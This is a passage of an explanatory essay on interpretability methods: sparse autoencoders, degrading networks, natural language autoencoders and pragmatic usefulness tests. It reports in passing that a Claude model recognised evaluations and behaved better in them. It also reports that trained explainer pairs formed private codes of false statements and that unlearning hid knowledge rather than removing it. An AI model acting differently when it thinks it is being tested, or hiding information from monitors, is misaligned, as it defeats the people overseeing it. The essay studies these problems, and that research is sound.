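It is less clear how far to degrade the network. Singular learning theory normally uses the loss difference at which memorising one more training example stops mattering. For n training examples this is roughly (log n)/n, or about 20 billionths for a billion examples, which is the same order of magnitude as the reduction in loss that justifies another parameter under MDL. Dmitry considers this level much too fine for interpretability and suggests using the gap in loss between the network and the best model available. If the best model has a loss of 2.5 and our network has a loss of 3.0, the gap is 0.5, and a behaviour counts as general if it survives when the network is degraded to 3.5. This rule gives no answer for the best model itself. In a reply to a comment, Dmitry calls even this kind of scale too fine for most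 current experiments and recommends degrading the network as far as possible while the effect remains visible.

The sampling takes at least as much computation as fine-tuning the network and at most as much as retraining it. Most researchers could do that for a small open model but not for a large one. Dmitry suggests experiments but reports none. One commenter suggested that some abilities, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt, may exist only above a certain scale, so a finding could vanish abruptly instead of fading. Another pointed out that two copies with the same loss can have lost different circuits, in which case one degraded copy isn't enough. Dmitry accepts that the noise will only partly switch off most circuits. Physicists can isolate a force by changing the temperature because different forces act at widely separated scales, but circuits probably aren't separated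 in this way.

The method in effect applies a fixed penalty per bit, which causes two further problems. On a stepped structure function, some levels of description score worse than a simpler or a more complex one whatever the penalty, so the degraded copies would probably skip them. And a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million hardly affects the average loss, so the noise can destroy it early. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour therefore can't dismiss a finding just because it disappears after slight degradation.

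### Checking one SAE

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 32,768 latents on 1,000-dimensional activations from a billion tokens. It has an L0 of 50 and explains 85% of the variance. One latent has the description "legal contracts" and an automatic interpretability score of 0.9. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

To get a curve instead of a point, the researcher trains another SAE with half as many latents and the same L0, which explains 84% of the variance. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the code identifying each active latent, or 50 bits per activation, and the extra dictionary entries add another quarter of a bit. By the rate-distortion formula, cutting the unexplained variance from 16% to 15% shortens the description of the residual by about 47 bits. The larger SAE therefore explains more variance but needs almost 4 more bits per activation, so by this measure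 its extra latents capture no structure.

The researcher then tries to predict the residual from the latents on fresh text. The researcher can't predict its direction, but its norm is reliably twice as large on code as on prose. The SAE has therefore failed to capture something about code, and the unexplained 15% isn't all noise.

A researcher who states a computing budget also has to say who the explanation is for and what that person can compute. The SAE saves no work for someone who wants to predict activations from text, because it computes its latents from the activations, and getting those requires running the network. Descriptions of the latents might save work if a reader could use them to guess when each latent is active.

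To build a null model, the researcher trains the same kind of SAE on a copy of the network with random weights, and finds a latent for the word "contract" that scores 0.88. If the original latent also responds only to that word, the network's training may have added nothing to it. If it responds to leases and warranties that never use the word as well, it probably reflects something the network learned.

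Retraining the SAE from another seed shows whether the latent depends on the seed, and retraining the network shows whether it depends on that particular training run. The two networks may represent the same thing with different directions, so the researcher looks for a latent in the second network that is active on the same passages. If there isn't one, the original latent can still be part of the first network's mechanism, but the researcher shouldn't claim that networks in general have it.

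Degrading the network can help show how general a latent is. A latent that disappears when the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.01 may depend on a few memorised documents, while one that remains at 3.5 is probably more general. The researcher can also switch the latent off while the network processes a contract. If the predictions don't change, the latent describes the activations but may play no part in how the network uses them.

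### Explanations written as text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into components and work out how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Explaining a network's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

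One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both first learn from summaries that another model wrote, reaching an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and raises explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

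This score has no penalty for the length of the text or for the reconstructor, which has most of the original model's layers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 500 tokens can carry up to 7,800 bits, so the text could contain a lot of information that a reader wouldn't notice.

The score also doesn't measure whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

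*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The test misses a lot, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but a rough correction for this raises the share to only about 8%. The reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing but became very poor when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist.

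Dingeto found a different problem using artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction relied on. For example, a pair might write "the lamp is red" for every broken lamp. Dingeto then gave the texts to a reconstructor that had never seen that pair's output. The share of coded statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still helped. A private code is a kind of overfitting to the training run, because it works on new inputs but not with a partner from another run.

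Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in NLAs for Claude models by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Explained variance hardly fell, so the NLAs probably don't hide much in wording or order. But these edits preserve the descriptions' claims, so the tests would miss a code made of false statements. Swapping in an independent reconstructor could reveal such a code.

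Invented detail is common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text. When they retrained NLAs for three models, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. An unsupported claim isn't always wrong about the network, because a model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" may represent a rabbit before the text mentions one. It is harder to defend claims that contradict the text in this way.

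The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions about a text, giving it either a description of that text or one of a closely related text with a different answer. This comparison works like a null model, since a description that conveys only the topic would help no more than the related text's description. After a few hundred training updates, the correct answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the right description as with the related one, up from 2 to 3 times at the start.

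Reconstruction can fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The statement "It points north or south" rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. But north and south average to zero, as do all four directions, so the statement doesn't reduce the smallest expected error. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy suggests north or east, the reconstructor can use the statement to choose north. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

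Another objection is that a verbaliser may only rewrite the text near the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions, although the verbalisers had been trained only on the original models. The verbalisers can't have copied the word, because it wasn't in the text, but they could have guessed it from the hints.

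In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B was better at judging a blogger's age, an essayist's native language or a book's period from NLA descriptions than from the documents themselves. But after 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the reconstructor had displaced details useful to an auditor.

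They also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this in a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. A vague claim is rarely false, just as "the network adds modulo 113" is true of every network that does the task.

Changing the network's activations is a more independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme, changed the rabbit in it to a mouse, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations, the line ended in the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description made Claude more likely to give the odd number a user had asked for, although its instructions rewarded even ones. Šekrst and Geld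 accept that this links the activation to the choice, but they point out that it doesn't show the activation holds a belief, because a representation of the instructions would respond in the same way.

### Is usefulness a better test?

Some researchers think scores like these are the wrong goal. The checks take a lot of compute, especially retraining, and so do text explanations. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and applying one to every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

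Code lengths also depend on arbitrary choices. In the example of the two SAEs, a code that gave shorter names to common latents could easily reverse a 4-bit difference. The choice of model class can matter even more, as it did for the string with ones only in even positions.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a different test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly, using empirical feedback to measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition study, recommends tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

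The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete mechanism or a code length to detect this change. But the correction was only partial, so 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate.

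Usefulness can also decide what counts as noise. The Jacobian lens is a linear map for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Researchers fit it by measuring how small changes in the activations affect later ones at many positions in text, then averaging the measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy measurements that corrupt the average. Their version of the lens groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but "noise" here means whatever makes the lens work worse.

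A usefulness test also needs controls. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Without both comparisons, we could conclude little about the neurons from a good detection rate.

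The NLA results depend in the same way on what other tools the auditors have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked automated auditors to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Auditors with an NLA could succeed without seeing the model's training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But when the auditors could search the pretraining documents, which described the behaviour, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

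Success at one task may not carry over to another. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, further training improved the detection of secret words but worsened other scores, so a researcher who tested only secret words would have kept training too long.

Measuring only the outcome can also hide how a method works. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If they had measured only the models' accuracy on hazardous questions, the resulting drop would have looked like success.
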